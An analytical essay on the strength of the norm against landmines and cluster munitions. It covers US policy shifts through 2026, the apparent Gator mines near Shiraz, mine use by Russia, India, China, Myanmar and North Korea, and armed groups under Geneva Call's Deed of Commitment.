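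The only known American use of antipersonnel mines after 1991 was in Afghanistan in 2002. Special operations troops set out the mines while waiting to be picked up by helicopter, according to Pentagon records cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). Brown called it "a single incident" in a 2022 briefing to reporters, according to TRT World's *White House announces US to limit use of anti-personnel landmines*. The Stimson Center says a single mine was used.

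The restraint in Iraq is more interesting because the mines were nearby. Small Arms Review reported that the United States had at least 90,000 antipersonnel mines in the Persian Gulf region around the time of the 2003 invasion. American policy at the time would have allowed pilots to drop Gator mines. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, warned before the war that moving mines through Qatar, a likely headquarters for the invasion, might put Qatar in breach of the Ottawa Convention, which it had joined. A partial ban could be expected to create this kind of friction with allies, but there is no evidence that it was decisive in Iraq.

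American forces then spent years in both countries without using mines again, although policy allowed it for much of that time. Bush's rules permitted non-persistent mines anywhere from February 2004 to September 2014, and Trump's did so again from January 2020 to June 2022. Those periods total about 13 years and include the heaviest fighting of both occupations. So the formal restrictions on use can't be the main reason the United States did not lay mines. Commanders either avoided them for political reasons or had little use for them.

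### Mines for Ukraine

The United States abandoned its restraint on transfers first, under the president who had adopted the 2022 policy. On 20 November 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin confirmed that the United States would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that officials said Russia was relying more on infantry and Ukraine needed to slow it down. Austin stressed that the mines would be non-persistent. The administration approved a second batch twelve days after the first.

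Biden's own policy had ruled out such transfers 29 months earlier, and he had called Trump's 2020 rules "reckless". Arms Control Today reported that the Biden administration described the shipments as a "limited exception", and that it was unclear whether Trump had continued them.

The decision did more harm to the treaty than a single broken promise would have, because Ukraine is a member and breaches the convention by acquiring the mines at all. The 2022 policy had also committed the United States not to assist or encourage anyone outside Korea to do what the convention forbids. The United States, a non-member that was supposed to be moving towards the treaty, was therefore helping a member to violate it. The decision came shortly before members met in Cambodia for a review conference, where mine survivors protested against it (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

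### The memorandum of December 2025

On 2 December 2025, after Trump had rescinded Biden's policy, Pete Hegseth, the head of the newly renamed Department of War, rescinded the Pentagon's rules for carrying it out. The memorandum (Department of War, 2025) took effect immediately and restored most of the 2020 policy, in places word for word. Combatant commanders again decide when to use mines, with no geographic limits, and tell the secretary afterwards. They still may not use persistent mines, and every activated mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days, with a back-up that deactivates it if self-destruction fails.

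The main difference from 2020 is that Trump's earlier policy continued destroying persistent mines in inactive storage, whereas Hegseth allowed the services to destroy only inoperable or unsafe mines. The Pentagon is therefore keeping working mines that its own rules forbid it to use in combat, and more of them than the few it needs for training. The simplest explanation is that someone wants the option of changing the rules again.

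Hegseth also ordered a review and asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. He left the reviewers little to decide, since he wrote that he expected the new policy to have no geographic limits, give authority to combatant commanders and restrict the destruction of stocks. It isn't publicly clear whether he has signed a final version. The interim rules apply until he does.

### The mines near Shiraz

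The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 26 March, photographs of small metal canisters around a village on the southern edge of Shiraz appeared online. Four munitions experts who reviewed the images for the Washington Post identified the canisters as BLU-91/B mines, the antivehicle mines in the Gator system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Open-source investigators at Bellingcat had already consulted three experts, who made the same identification. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), a database of weapons photographed in conflicts, notes that one mine still had the remains of a square adaptor, which shows that it fell from an air-dropped bomb.

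American aircraft very likely dropped the mines. No other party to the war is known to have Gator mines, and The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) reported in early April that a US fighter had been pictured carrying them. However, CBS News could not independently verify the images in its report, *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, and Dimitri Lascaris, the Canadian journalist who posted some of them, was travelling with Iranian government representatives. US Central Command declined to comment.

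The purpose was probably the same as in 1991. The village is about three miles from one of several Iranian missile sites, and mines on the nearby roads would make it harder for mobile launchers to reach the sites. Iranian state media reported several deaths. Witnesses told Lascaris that one of the dead was a 31-year-old father killed when he picked up a mine.

Outside experts have so far identified only antivehicle mines. The Ottawa Convention does not ban these, and Biden's 2022 policy, which covered only antipersonnel mines, would not have forbidden them either. Gator bombs often carry antipersonnel mines too, but it is not known whether these bombs did. According to Common Dreams, an analyst at the intelligence company Janes told Bellingcat that no antipersonnel mines were visible but that people might not have found them yet.

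The absence of antipersonnel mines from the photographs doesn't show that none were used, because Lascaris saw only four mines. If those four came at random from a standard air force load of 72 antivehicle and 22 antipersonnel mines, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all four were antivehicle mines. This calculation assumes that people were equally likely to find either type, which may be wrong.

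The campaigners' *Landmine Monitor 2026* states that US forces "may have used" Gator antivehicle mines in Iran and lists the United States only as a possible user, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Among states outside the treaty, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) names only Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as recent users of antipersonnel mines.

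### Did stigma hold the United States back?

The political scientist Richard Price explained in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) how campaigners had turned governments against a weapon that nearly every army owned. They publicised the injuries and linked mines to existing norms, such as the duty to spare civilians and the revulsion at chemical weapons. This shifted the burden of proof to governments that wanted to keep mines. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), Adam Bower extended the argument to states that had not joined the mine ban treaty. He argued that a treaty can change what states expect of one another even if the strongest never join, and that great powers outside it then come under pressure to adjust their behaviour and defend any exceptions they keep.

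American policy fits this account well up to 2022. Clinton, Obama and Biden all treated joining the treaty as the eventual goal and Korea as an exception that had to be justified. Even Trump's two policies kept the ban on using persistent mines and presented the mines they still allowed as safer for civilians. The stockpile also shrank, from more than six million hand-laid antipersonnel mines of two types alone in 1990 to about three million antipersonnel mines of all types by 2022. A government indifferent to the treaty would have had less reason to accept these limits and reductions.

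It is much harder to show that stigma stopped American troops from laying mines, because there is a strong rival explanation, which is that they had little use for them. After 1991 the United States mostly fought wars in which it was advancing quickly or patrolling roads it needed to keep open, and it was rarely short of soldiers to hold ground against an attack. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said in 1995 that he knew of no case from Korea to the Gulf War in which American mines had really channelled the enemy. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that opposes mines, quotes him as adding, "We kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else" (FCNL 2021). GAO's casualty figures for 1991 do not support that claim, but they do not rule it out, because it is unknown whose mines caused 46 of the casualties.

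American troops also had substitutes. They could protect a small position with Claymores, which fire fragments in one direction and are legal under the Ottawa Convention when a soldier triggers them. Drones and guided weapons took over some of the watching of ground and keeping enemies off it. Stigma may have contributed, because Clinton's promises gave the Pentagon a reason to look for alternatives, but most of these technologies would have been developed anyway.

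After 1991 the United States stopped using antivehicle mines as well as antipersonnel ones, even though the treaty does not cover antivehicle mines. If the treaty's stigma were the main cause of American restraint, the United States should have kept using them. Gator's mixed load partly explains why it did not, since a commander who wanted to avoid antipersonnel mines might have left the whole system in storage. But American artillery also had shells that held only antivehicle mines, and there is no known use of those either. The most likely reason is that commanders saw little need for mines of any kind.

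The events of 2024 and 2026 support the same conclusion. The Biden administration set aside its own policy on antipersonnel mines once Ukraine needed to stop infantry. Gator mines appeared within a month of the start of the 2026 war, when American commanders again had mobile missile launchers to hunt. If the mines near Shiraz were all antivehicle mines, that would suggest that some reluctance to use antipersonnel mines has survived, but proof that antipersonnel mines were among them would suggest that it has not.

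On this evidence, stigma probably explains more than half of the change in declared policy and of the fall in the stockpile, but only about a fifth of the non-use. Bower's argument is therefore right about what American governments felt obliged to say and promise. It is not yet supported by a case in which American troops badly needed antipersonnel mines, had them, and did not use them.

### Restraint that one signature can end

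Three of the last four changes in American policy came within six years, and each followed a change of party in the White House. None required a vote in Congress. The 2025 memorandum took effect the day Hegseth signed it, and less than four months later, mines that were almost certainly American were lying outside Shiraz.

The limits that survived both of Trump's policies tend to be ones that a directive cannot easily undo. The United States is a party to Amended Protocol II, so it must still fit self-destruct mechanisms to the antipersonnel mines it scatters from a distance. Commanders can now use mines almost anywhere, but for the time being they must draw on a stock that earlier administrations reduced by destroying mines. The Stimson Center reports that the remaining mines date from 1997 or before.

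Obama and Biden both adopted a policy of no antipersonnel mines outside Korea. The United States would have accepted something close to that as law in 1997 if the other delegations at Oslo had granted its exception for Korea and it had given up the one for mixed systems. A treaty member that gave notice of withdrawal on 2 December 2025 would have stayed bound until at least June 2026, more than two months after the mines appeared near Shiraz. But the Senate might never have supplied the two-thirds majority needed to ratify the treaty, and Finland and India, which have long borders of their own, could have asked why Korea's deserved an exception and theirs did not.

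## Russia, China, India and other users outside the treaties

American restraint is a poor test of stigma because American commanders seldom needed mines. Russia, India and China have long land borders and have fought over parts of them, so each would have more use for mines in a war. Russia and India have both laid mines on a very large scale since the Ottawa Convention opened for signature. China has not, but it also hasn't fought a war in that time.

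### Russia

Russian troops laid mines in both Chechen wars, the second of which began in 1999, and Russian officials told campaigners in 2006 that the troops were still laying them. Russia was less open about cluster munitions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia/Georgia* (2009), Russia and Georgia both used them in the week-long war of August 2008, less than three months after governments had agreed on the Oslo convention in Dublin. Georgia admitted using them, but Russia denied it, and years later also denied dropping cluster munitions in Syria.

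According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to the most widespread use of antipersonnel mines in decades. The campaign's researchers have identified at least 13 types that Russian forces have laid there. Many date from Soviet times, but the POM-3, which detects footsteps with a seismic sensor, is new. Russia first showed it publicly in exercises in 2021, and markings on one delivery canister give that year as the date of manufacture. Russia was therefore still bringing new antipersonnel mines into service 24 years after the Mine Ban Treaty was signed in Ottawa.

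Russian forces have also begun laying several old types of mine with small drones, as their own social media posts have shown since late 2023. These include the PFM-1, a plastic mine with only 37 grams of explosive. An open-source account from September 2024, which the campaign cites, describes how this works against supply lines. A drone drops a cassette of 26 mines on a road at dusk, a truck hits them in the dark and loses its tyres, and drones destroy the stranded truck the next day.

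Drones have dropped the same mines on residential streets in and around the city of Kherson. A resident of nearby Antonivka said some came down in plastic bags, possibly as a disguise. Human Rights Watch connects this practice with dozens of civilian deaths and hundreds of injuries. In its account of the same research, the landmine campaign links only "several injuries" to the mines in the footage, so the larger toll probably includes people hit by grenades and other munitions from drones.

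Some of Russia's mine use breaks even the weaker rule it accepted. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires antipersonnel mines dropped from aircraft to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Russian drones have dropped the PMN-4, a pressure mine with no such mechanism. In November 2024 Ukraine and 45 other delegations complained to the CCW about Russian breaches and about drones dropping mines on populated areas. The Russian ambassador had called the CCW more robust than the Ottawa Convention, but it has not stopped Russia from dropping mines by drone.

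Russia has also used cluster munitions throughout the war in Ukraine, some of them made in North Korea. In July 2023, President Vladimir Putin told state television that Russia had plenty of them but had not used any so far, although investigators had been documenting Russian cluster attacks for more than a year. He added that American officials had once called their use a crime, and said he agreed.

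### India

India's largest use of mines came after gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001. The government blamed groups based in Pakistan and sent the army to the border. Over the next seven months, the army laid an estimated two million mines, about 17 times as many as the United States used in the Gulf War. Pakistan also mined its side of the border. This was probably the most extensive mine-laying between the signing of the Ottawa Convention and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and it was done on farmland that was in use.

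No war followed, but the mines killed and injured hundreds of people, including soldiers laying or lifting them and villagers living nearby. The army began clearing the minefields once the crisis eased in late 2002, and India later reported that it had removed nearly all the mines. India did not deny the operation, and it paid farmers for the loss of their land. It had accepted Amended Protocol II, which allows a government to mine its border if it marks, monitors and later clears the minefields, so officials could say they were meeting a legal standard.

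India has not laid mines on that scale again. In May 2025 it fought Pakistan for four days, mostly with missiles, aircraft and drones, and the campaign's researchers list only armed groups as new users of mines in India that year. Such a short, long-range conflict gave the army little reason to mine the border, so the difference from 2001 reflects the kind of fighting more than a change in India's attitude to mines. Older minefields remain along the disputed line that divides Kashmir.

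Human Rights Watch lists India, along with Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea, as a state that appears to be actively producing or developing antipersonnel mines.

### China

China's record looks the best of the three. It laid large minefields along its border with Vietnam during and after their 1979 war, and its army cleared the Chinese side in several operations between the 1990s and 2018. China is not known to have used antipersonnel mines in recent decades. The landmine campaign has no evidence that China is making them now, and keeps it on its list of producers only because Beijing has never promised to stop for good.

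China's stockpile seems to have shrunk as well. Outside researchers once estimated it at 110 million antipersonnel mines, more than any other country's. In 2014 Chinese officials said it was below five million. Nobody outside China has checked either number, so the size of the reduction is unknown, and part of the apparent drop may only reflect an error in the earlier estimate.

China reported destroying old mines that did not meet the standards of Amended Protocol II. It had accepted that protocol but refused to join the Ottawa Convention, so the protocol, though weaker, probably contributed more to any reduction. Armies also have their own reasons to discard mines that are decades old.

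Cluster munitions are a useful comparison because China has accepted no special rule on them. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists China, India and Russia among seven countries with evidence of production in 2026. China is not known to have used cluster munitions, but a country at peace doesn't need to. China has given up very little so far by restraining itself on mines, and it would be unwise to assume that this restraint would last through a war over the Himalayan border or Taiwan.

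### The other users

**Myanmar** has had the most recorded mine casualties of any country for three years running. The army has laid mines every year since the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began its reports in 1999, and has laid more since the coup of February 2021. It lays them mostly around bases and outposts, but also around phone towers and pipelines. Its opponents lay mines too. By 2026, almost two-thirds of the country's townships had some contamination, according to the Los Angeles Times.

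Myanmar's army shows little embarrassment about using landmines. Defence officials told the campaign's researchers in 2019 that troops lay mines where they are under attack. In January 2024, soldiers near the town of Buthidaung demanded 1.5 million kyats, about $700, from a farmer whose cow had stepped on one of their mines. He couldn't pay, so they butchered the cow. Soldiers have also forced civilians to walk ahead of them through mined areas, and five people reportedly died this way in Magway region in September 2025.

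**North Korea** has been laying mines along its borders with South Korea and China. South Korean soldiers have watched North Korean troops continue the work in the demilitarized zone despite explosions that killed or injured some of them. Some of the new mines are on Arrowhead Hill, where the two Koreas had earlier cleared mines together. The mines on the Chinese border are apparently meant to stop defectors and smugglers. In August 2024, authorities in a Chinese border county warned residents to keep away from the river in case floods had moved the mines.

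Iran's use of mines is harder to document. People in its south-eastern province of Sistan-Balochistan say that the Revolutionary Guards lay unmarked mines near the borders with Pakistan and Afghanistan, and sometimes move them. The victims are mostly farmers, refugees and people who carry fuel across the border. The researchers accept that Iran has laid new mines but often cannot date them.

Human Rights Watch reports that five states outside the Oslo convention used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Iran used them repeatedly against Israel in 2026. Myanmar's army delivered them by air strike and artillery, according to DVB (2026), a Burmese news organisation. Thailand used them against Cambodia during the 2025 border fighting.

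Ukraine has fired cluster munitions since the first year of the full-scale war. When the United States agreed to supply its own in July 2023, the Ukrainian defence minister publicly promised not to fire them into Russia or at cities, to record where they landed and to clear those areas first. Ukrainian and Russian attacks account for most of the recent harm from cluster munitions worldwide. Attacks in 2025 caused 946 recorded casualties, 902 in Ukraine and 44 in Myanmar.

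The countries that have used cluster munitions are still a small minority of the states outside the convention. UN News (2025) reports that only ten countries had used them in the fifteen years since the convention took effect.

### Allegations that nobody has confirmed

Several other accusations of cluster-munition use may be true, but monitors could not verify them. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest cluster-munition findings, lists reports of use by Israel or the United States in Iran, by Pakistan in Afghanistan, by Houthi forces in Israel, and by Israel in Lebanon. A researcher told The National, for its *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), that there had also been allegations of Israeli use in Palestine since 2023. The monitors confirmed that cluster munitions were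 used in northern Mali in May 2026, but did not confirm who used them.

On mines, the main unresolved accusation is against Cambodia, a member of the Ottawa Convention. Thailand, also a member, says Cambodian soldiers laid new PMN-2 mines along the border, where explosions from 16 July 2025 onward injured Thai soldiers on patrol, several of whom lost a leg or foot. Cambodia says the mines were old and lay on its own territory. A British-based mine specialist who examined photographs of the mines judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most, and that a flood could not have cleaned and then neatly reburied them. His assessment makes new mine-laying likely but doesn't establish who was responsible.

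### What these governments say

One sign of a norm's strength is whether states that break it lie about it. A government that denies using a weapon presumably expects some adverse consequences from admitting it, whereas one that publicly defends using it expects few. The table compares the six non-members whose mine policies matter most here.

| State | Antipersonnel mine use | Public position | Vote on the mine-ban resolution, December 2024 |
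|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Extensive in Ukraine since 2022 | Mines are an effective way to secure borders | Against |
| India | None known on a large scale since 2002 | Supports the aims, needs mines for long borders | Abstained |
| China | None known in recent decades | Supports the aims, prefers Amended Protocol II | In favour |
| Myanmar | Every year since 1999 | Army has acknowledged mining its positions | In favour |
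| Iran | Reported on its eastern borders | Supports the aims, cites security needs | Abstained |
| North Korea | On both land borders | Told the UN Command of plans to fortify the border | Abstained |

None of the three heaviest users has tried hard to hide its mines. Russian soldiers post videos of themselves dropping them, and North Korean troops lay them in view of the other side. Judging by this openness, these governments lose almost nothing by violating the norm against antipersonnel mines. Russian officials still invoke the norm against others. In 2022, while their own army was laying mines across Ukraine, they accused Ukraine of scattering PFM-1 mines over Donetsk and brought the matter to the United Nations.

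Russia denies using cluster munitions even though it says they are lawful, which is better evidence that a norm is working. The denials may have less to do with the Oslo convention than with civilian deaths. Cluster attacks on towns kill civilians within seconds, often in front of cameras, and a government accused of that has reason to deny it whatever weapon it used. But Putin's remark in 2023 was about the weapon itself. He evidently thought it worth claiming that Russia had not used cluster munitions and that the Americans were in the wrong for supplying them, though the claim did nothing to protect the people under attack.

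The Thai-Cambodian conflict allows a closer comparison, because both governments belong to the mine ban and neither belongs to the cluster ban. When Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines, it used the convention's procedure to ask the UN Secretary-General to obtain an explanation. Cambodia denied the accusation and sent a reply. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports that the Thai military, accused of firing cluster munitions in the same days of fighting, appeared to admit it. This is only one case, but it suggests that admitting the use of a weapon is far more damaging for a government that has joined a treaty against it than for one that faces only a general stigma.

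Israel and Cambodia have not joined the ban, but both protested in 2025 about the alleged use of cluster munitions against them. Campaigners cite these protests as another sign of stigma. The evidence is weak because governments protest about most weapons that land on their territory, and Israel agreed in September 2025 to make new cluster munitions for the United States.

### What the UN votes are worth

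From 1997 to 2022 no country voted against the yearly General Assembly resolution on the mine ban. Voting for it has sometimes been a step towards joining the treaty. The campaign names 13 states that supported the resolution for years and then joined, though two of them, Estonia and Finland, have since left. China has voted in favour for two decades without joining. Singapore also votes in favour, but says a blanket ban may be counterproductive.

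Myanmar has supported the resolution since 2022 even though its army lays mines, because the army does not control the country's vote at the UN. The elected government that the army overthrew appointed Myanmar's ambassador in New York, and he kept the seat after the coup. His vote is therefore not evidence of what the generals think of the treaty. It isn't wholly consistent with conduct on his own side either, since some of the resistance forces that support the ousted government also lay mines.

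If Myanmar's vote is read this way, the votes match conduct fairly well. In December 2024, 33 states were outside the mine ban. Fifteen of them abstained or voted against, and researchers recorded three of those (Russia, Iran and North Korea) laying mines over roughly the following year. Among the other 18, they recorded only Myanmar doing so. The numbers are small, and voting probably doesn't restrain anyone. A government that expects to need mines has reason both to lay them and to withhold its support.

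Russia's change from abstaining to voting against is therefore notable, as is a more recent change by the United States. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 that have not joined the convention, supported the equivalent resolution on cluster munitions. Only Russia and the United States opposed it. The United States did so for the first time, in peacetime and with nothing obvious to gain, which suggests that the present administration sees almost no disadvantage in opposing the resolution publicly.

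### Why stigma was weaker than in Washington

Although Bush and Trump loosened some of the rules, Clinton, Obama and Biden treated antipersonnel mines as something to apologise for and phase out. The leaders of Russia and Myanmar felt no such need. One explanation is that campaigners could lobby Congress but could do nothing comparable in Russia, China or Myanmar. India does not fit this explanation. In 2001 it had competitive elections, a free press and its own landmine campaigners, but its voters were far more worried about Pakistan than about the Ottawa Convention, and it mined its western border from end to end.

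Borders and front lines explain more, and they account for much of the apparent difference between the United States and the other governments in this section. Nearly all of those that laid mines did so along a land frontier or front line where they expected soldiers, insurgents, smugglers or refugees to cross on foot. Antipersonnel mines are best suited to stopping such crossings. The United States has had no such line of its own to hold except in Korea, the one place for which it insisted on keeping the mines.

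The third explanation is dependence on allies. Most of America's closest partners belonged to the Ottawa Convention and could object to American mines, but Russia's partners lack that leverage over Moscow. Belarus and Tajikistan belong to the convention but rely on Russia for their security. India has no formal allies, and China's only treaty ally is North Korea.

The landmine campaign lists 46 countries besides Ukraine that have condemned or expressed concern about Russian mine use since 2022. All but eight are European, and most were already arming Ukraine or imposing sanctions on Russia, so they had little left to threaten. None is African, although Africa has about fifty members of the treaty and some of the world's most heavily mined land. Criticism from states whose votes and trade Russia wants might have embarrassed it, but most of those states have not singled it out.

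A hostile land border probably accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between these governments and Washington before 2025. The lack of allies in the treaty accounts for perhaps a fifth, and weaker domestic campaigns for the rest. India's record is the main reason for the low domestic estimate. The estimate for allies is the least certain, because no large power has yet fought a war in which it both badly needed mines and depended on treaty members. Ukraine comes closest, and most of the treaty members it depends on kept sending it weapons after it started using mines.

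## Armed groups and improvised mines

Only states can join the Ottawa Convention. It deals with rebels indirectly, by requiring each member to punish anyone who lays antipersonnel mines on its territory. That threat does little to deter fighters who already risk prison or death by taking up arms, so armed groups are outside the ban, much as Russia and India are. Unlike those countries, they have no arms industry and few legal sources of weapons, so cutting off the supply of mines should affect them more.

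### What counts as an improvised mine

A group that can't buy or capture factory mines can make its own from explosives and everyday materials. Many groups have easy access to explosives and know how to make mines, according to *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011).

The Ottawa Convention defines antipersonnel mines by what triggers them, so the definition covers homemade devices too, as the International Campaign to Ban Landmines explains. It includes a bomb that a passer-by sets off but not one that a watching fighter detonates.

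This distinction makes improvised mines hard to count. Local media in Myanmar often describe roadside bombs detonated on command as "landmines". In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, researchers often cannot confirm that the victim triggered the device.

Improvised mines caused 33 percent of the casualties that Landmine Monitor recorded for 2024. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 1,530 casualties, or 22 percent, which was still more than any other type of device caused. The 2025 figure includes devices set off by vehicles, and the 2024 figure probably does too, so the share from improvised antipersonnel mines alone is smaller.

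The data allow only a rough comparison over the longer term. The Monitor's breakdown for 1999 to 2008 leaves at most 13 percent for improvised mines, though researchers probably counted some of them under other headings. The share has probably risen since then, but the size of the increase is unknown. The drop in 2025 doesn't show that the problem is shrinking, since The National reports that the threat from improvised mines increased that year.

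### Where groups lay mines

In 2010-11, researchers confirmed mine use by armed groups in four countries, the fewest since their reports began in 1999. They listed 13 countries for the period from mid-2024 to October 2025. For the latest period, 2025-26, Human Rights Watch names Colombia, India, Myanmar, Pakistan and Sudan, along with parts of Western and Central Africa including Burkina Faso, Mali and the Chad Basin.

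Colombia has the most detailed records. Its government counted 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024 and 788 in the first seven months of 2025, a rise from about 84 a month to 113. It attributed 70 percent of the 2024 incidents to dissidents from the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army that made peace with the government in 2016. A promise by a group's leaders to give up mines is much less effective if some fighters leave the group and still know how to make them.

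Pakistan's numbers are smaller but have grown faster. A local partner of the landmine campaign counted five incidents in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 43 in 2024. In most of them, nobody knows who laid the mine. In India, researchers have attributed civilian casualties every year since 2009 to improvised mines laid by Maoist insurgents.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports that the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group in Myanmar, took control of the border with Bangladesh in 2024 and opened paths through the minefields there. The group then charged travellers for a guide. One woman said that she and her brother paid 10,000 kyats each, a little under $5.

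The groups include mercenaries as well as insurgents. Researchers attribute deaths in Mali and the Central African Republic to devices left by the Russian Wagner Group.

### The Deed of Commitment

Members of the landmine campaign founded Geneva Call, a Swiss non-governmental organisation, in 2000 because they expected mines to remain a problem for as long as rebels kept laying them. A group that cannot sign a treaty can sign Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment instead, and the Canton of Geneva keeps the signed document. The Deed is meant for organised armed groups outside state control that have mainly political aims, including unrecognised governments but not ordinary criminal gangs.

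The text, published by Geneva Call (2023), copies the Ottawa Convention's core prohibitions but is stricter in some ways. It covers any device that a person can in practice set off, whatever the maker intended, including antivehicle mines that a person can trigger. It also has no exception for keeping mines for training. However, it sets no deadline for destroying stocks. Leaders must discipline fighters who break the rules, but Geneva Call can sanction the group itself only by publicising the breach.

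Signatories report to Geneva Call on their own compliance. Geneva Call can check those reports against information from local organisations and other outsiders, and its staff visit signatories' territory. A group consents to inspections when it signs, whereas the members of the Ottawa Convention have to vote before they can send experts to a suspected violator.

The system worked fairly well in its first twelve years, according to Bongard and Somer, who were both on Geneva Call's staff. By February 2012, 38 of the 41 signatories had reported on their compliance. Geneva Call had visited 29 of them, and none had refused a visit. Governments had blocked access to five others, usually for reasons of security or politics. The Ottawa Convention's members had never sent a fact-finding mission, despite credible allegations against several of them.

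Signings have slowed a great deal since then. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted 48 signatories in late 2025, seven more than in 2012, though Geneva Call gives the total as 49. At least 70 armed groups have promised to stop using mines since 1997, including those that made their own declarations or gave up mines in a peace accord. No group made such a promise between January 2024 and October 2025. Many of the promises have lapsed, since 19 of the first 41 signatories had dissolved, disarmed or joined a government by 2012.

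The stocks that signatories destroyed are small compared with those of states. By 2012 they had destroyed more than 20,000 antipersonnel mines. Geneva Call's *Statement on Stockpile Destruction* (2008) reports that the Polisario Front, the independence movement in Western Sahara, had destroyed 8,642 by May 2008. The total had reached 20,493 by January 2019, when Geneva Call announced that the Polisario Front had finished. The Polisario Front did this with little help, but most signatories lack the expertise. Geneva Call (2007) complained that it had been asking for assistance since 2003 and that thieves could steal the mines in the meantime.

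### Puntland and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front

The authorities of Puntland, a self-governing region of north-eastern Somalia, signed the Deed in 2002. In November 2006 they were preparing to fight the Islamic Courts Union, which controlled most of the rest of the country. A UN monitoring group reported that Ethiopia had sent Puntland 180 antipersonnel mines and 340 mines of unspecified type. Puntland and Ethiopia denied it, and the monitoring group never answered Geneva Call's questions about its evidence.

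In July 2007 Puntland's military commander let Geneva Call inspect weapons stores in several of the camps named in the UN report. The inspectors found 12 antivehicle mines and the 48 antipersonnel mines that Puntland had declared in 2004, but no other mines. The Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance organisation, destroyed the 48 mines a year later.

This is good evidence that Puntland kept its promise, but not proof. Eight months was long enough to move 180 mines elsewhere. The Mines Advisory Group later destroyed another 460 antipersonnel mines in Puntland, so the first declaration may have been incomplete. But nobody reported new antipersonnel mines in the fighting of late 2006, and Puntland opened its stores to outsiders while it had enemies nearby. Ethiopia belonged to the Ottawa Convention, yet the other members never sent anyone to look there.

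The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, then a rebel army in the southern Philippines, was one of the first groups to sign the Deed and soon broke it. In 2002 it admitted to Geneva Call's investigators that its fighters had used improvised devices that they meant to trigger by hand. The investigators concluded that a passer-by could have set off some of them, which made them mines under the Deed. The Front's leaders had believed the devices were allowed, and they agreed to stop using them.

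The government accused the Front again in 2008, after a peace agreement collapsed. Fighting delayed the investigation until November 2009. The investigators confirmed mine use in two incidents and thought it probable in a third. In one case they judged that forces associated with the Front were probably involved, but they could not prove it. The Front stayed in the scheme, and Geneva Call (2022) joined it in celebrating twenty years of its commitment.

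The Front's devices of 2002 were the only breach for which Geneva Call had found conclusive evidence by early 2012. That record probably understates the breaches, because it is hard to establish who laid a mine. Türkiye blamed the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had signed the Deed in 2006, for mines that killed seven soldiers in May 2009. Official documents later published by a Turkish newspaper indicated that the army had laid them, according to Geneva Call's *New allegations on mine use by the Turkish armed forces*. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor reports that the PKK admits using mines that its fighters detonate on command but denies using victim-activated ones. Its armed wing did acknowledge involvement in an antitank-mine incident that killed four civilians in August 2010, according to Geneva Call's *Recent visit to Iraqi Kurdistan to monitor implementation* (2010).

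Puntland, the Polisario Front and the Moro Front all governed territory or hoped to, which gave them reason to want the respect of foreign governments, so stigma probably had some influence on them. It has less effect on a group that foreign governments already treat as a terrorist organisation and that has no prospect of recognition. None of the signatories in 2012 came from Colombia or Pakistan, where armed groups were then among the main users of mines.

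### Did the ban cut off the supply?

Supporters of the ban can claim that it made factory mines harder for armed groups to get. Nobody can steal, capture or buy a mine that a member state has destroyed. The ban on transfers should also discourage governments from giving mines to friendly militias, as Ethiopia allegedly did in Puntland.

The total of 55 million mines destroyed overstates this effect. A mine in a Finnish depot was never likely to reach an insurgent in Mali. The stocks that matter are in or near countries with rebellions, and some of those countries, including India, Pakistan and Myanmar, never joined the convention. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to the highest number since 2011. Armies probably caused much of that increase, but it shows that factory-made mines have not become scarce everywhere.

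A second claim is that armed groups responded to the shortage by making their own mines. The Sahel seems to fit, since the region's states belong to the treaty, so their armies should have few mines to lose, and the groups there lay improvised ones. India fits badly, because the Maoists also improvise mines even though the government kept its own and still makes them. The Maoists may improvise because Indian depots are well guarded, but the treaty cannot have caused a shortage by emptying those depots.

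Timing also counts against the second claim. The FARC and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka were already using improvised devices alongside antipersonnel mines in the treaty's first decade. Many of Myanmar's resistance groups formed only after the 2021 coup, so they had no earlier supply of factory mines to replace. Improvised mines have spread largely because more insurgencies have fighters who know how to make them.

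There is little direct evidence on either claim, so these estimates are rough. The ban has probably cut armed groups' access to factory mines by between a third and a half in member states, and by much less elsewhere. Perhaps a quarter of the improvised mines groups lay today replace factory mines they would otherwise have had. If so, the ban reduced the number of mines armed groups had, but local manufacture offset a good part of that reduction.

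A ban on supplying a weapon works against those who can't make it themselves. Few rebels could build an equivalent of the American Gator system or of Russia's POM-3 with its seismic sensor, so a group that wants such a weapon has to get it from a state. The ban fails against simple mines, because a group can make them from ordinary parts that have too many other uses for governments to control them all. Armies can also avoid relying on suppliers this way. In December 2024 a Ukrainian organisation said it had begun making antipersonnel mines on 3D printers before Washington agreed to send any, and was collecting components for 10,000 of them.

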